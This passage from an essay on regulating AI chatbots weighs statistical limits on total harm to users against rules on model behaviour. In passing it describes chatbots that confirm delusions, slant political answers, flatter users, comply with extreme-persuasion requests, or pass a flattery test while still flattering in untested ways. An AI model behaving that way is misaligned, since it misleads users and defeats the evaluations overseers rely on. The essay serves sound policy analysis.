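None of these definitions, thresholds or tests bounds the total effect across all users. Most of them concern someone deliberately using a model to manipulate people, whereas the invented chatbot causes harm without anyone intending it. The tests of even-handedness and self-harm conversations are closer to what is needed to set a bound, but a developer would still have to connect the scores to real use and to what happens to users.

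### Objections to the argument

A bound covers only the harms that somebody thought to list. A developer could show that its chatbot causes very few hospital admissions without detecting that the chatbot damages people's marriages. Listing more outcomes helps, but with 50 outcomes and a 95% upper limit for each, two or three of the true effects would be expected to exceed their limits by chance.

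Broad outcomes, such as all hospital admissions, include harms that nobody anticipated, but they are noisier. If 10% of people go to hospital in a year, a trial with 10,000 people per group that finds no difference is still compatible with as many as about 698,000 extra admissions, more than twice the number for the narrower outcome. A developer could reasonably compromise by setting limits for a few specific harms and one or two broad ones, and continuing to check case reports for unexpected harms. It should then claim only that it has bounded the listed harms.

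A trial measures the net effect on an outcome, so it already counts both benefits and harms to that outcome. Comparing different outcomes, such as better exam results and extra hospital admissions, requires a judgment about their value, and the people who benefit may not be the people harmed. The trial that can't rule out 326,000 extra cases is equally compatible with 326,000 cases prevented, so a developer can't use the optimistic end of the interval as evidence of a benefit and ignore the other end.

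The objection is strongest when no feasible study could show that a chatbot's harm is below the limit. A regulator that insisted on such proof would ban harmless and even helpful chatbots. It could instead allow a release in stages, adding users only as the upper bound on the estimated harm fell, or accept a higher limit for a product with well-established benefits. Either choice would at least make clear how much possible harm the regulator had accepted.

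Persuasion raises a different difficulty, because changing people's minds isn't necessarily harmful. Tappin points out that mass persuasion is a normal part of democracy and can bring about social progress. A chatbot that changes votes with accurate evidence and reasonable arguments isn't obviously doing harm, while many political advertisements are full of spin and selective facts. A limit on the total number of changed minds would be a mistake because it would also penalise a chatbot for correcting false beliefs about vaccines.

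A better limit would cover changes that users would object to if they knew the reason for them, such as those caused by false claims or a hidden slant towards one party. Auditors could ask a chatbot matching questions about opposing policies and check whether it treats the policies differently. They would still have to decide what even-handed treatment means when the evidence favours one side.

These difficulties lead some people to prefer limits on what a model does over limits on what happens to its users. A rule might forbid a chatbot to confirm delusions, favour a political party unasked or flatter users more than a set amount. Testers can check compliance before release, within days and without medical records. They can also tell which provider broke the rule, which would avoid much of the trouble courts have with causation.

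Behaviour tests can reveal large differences between developers. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, and the researchers needed no tricks to get round its safeguards. No trial of health or opinions could have identified that difference so easily. But the tests measured responses to requests for propaganda, and a model that always refuses such requests could still slant its everyday answers.

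Behaviour limits are probably better for controlling a model day to day, but they don't replace an outcome limit. The right limit on flattery depends on what flattery does to people and how many people receive it. A model might also pass a flattery test after training but still agree with users in ways the test doesn't cover.
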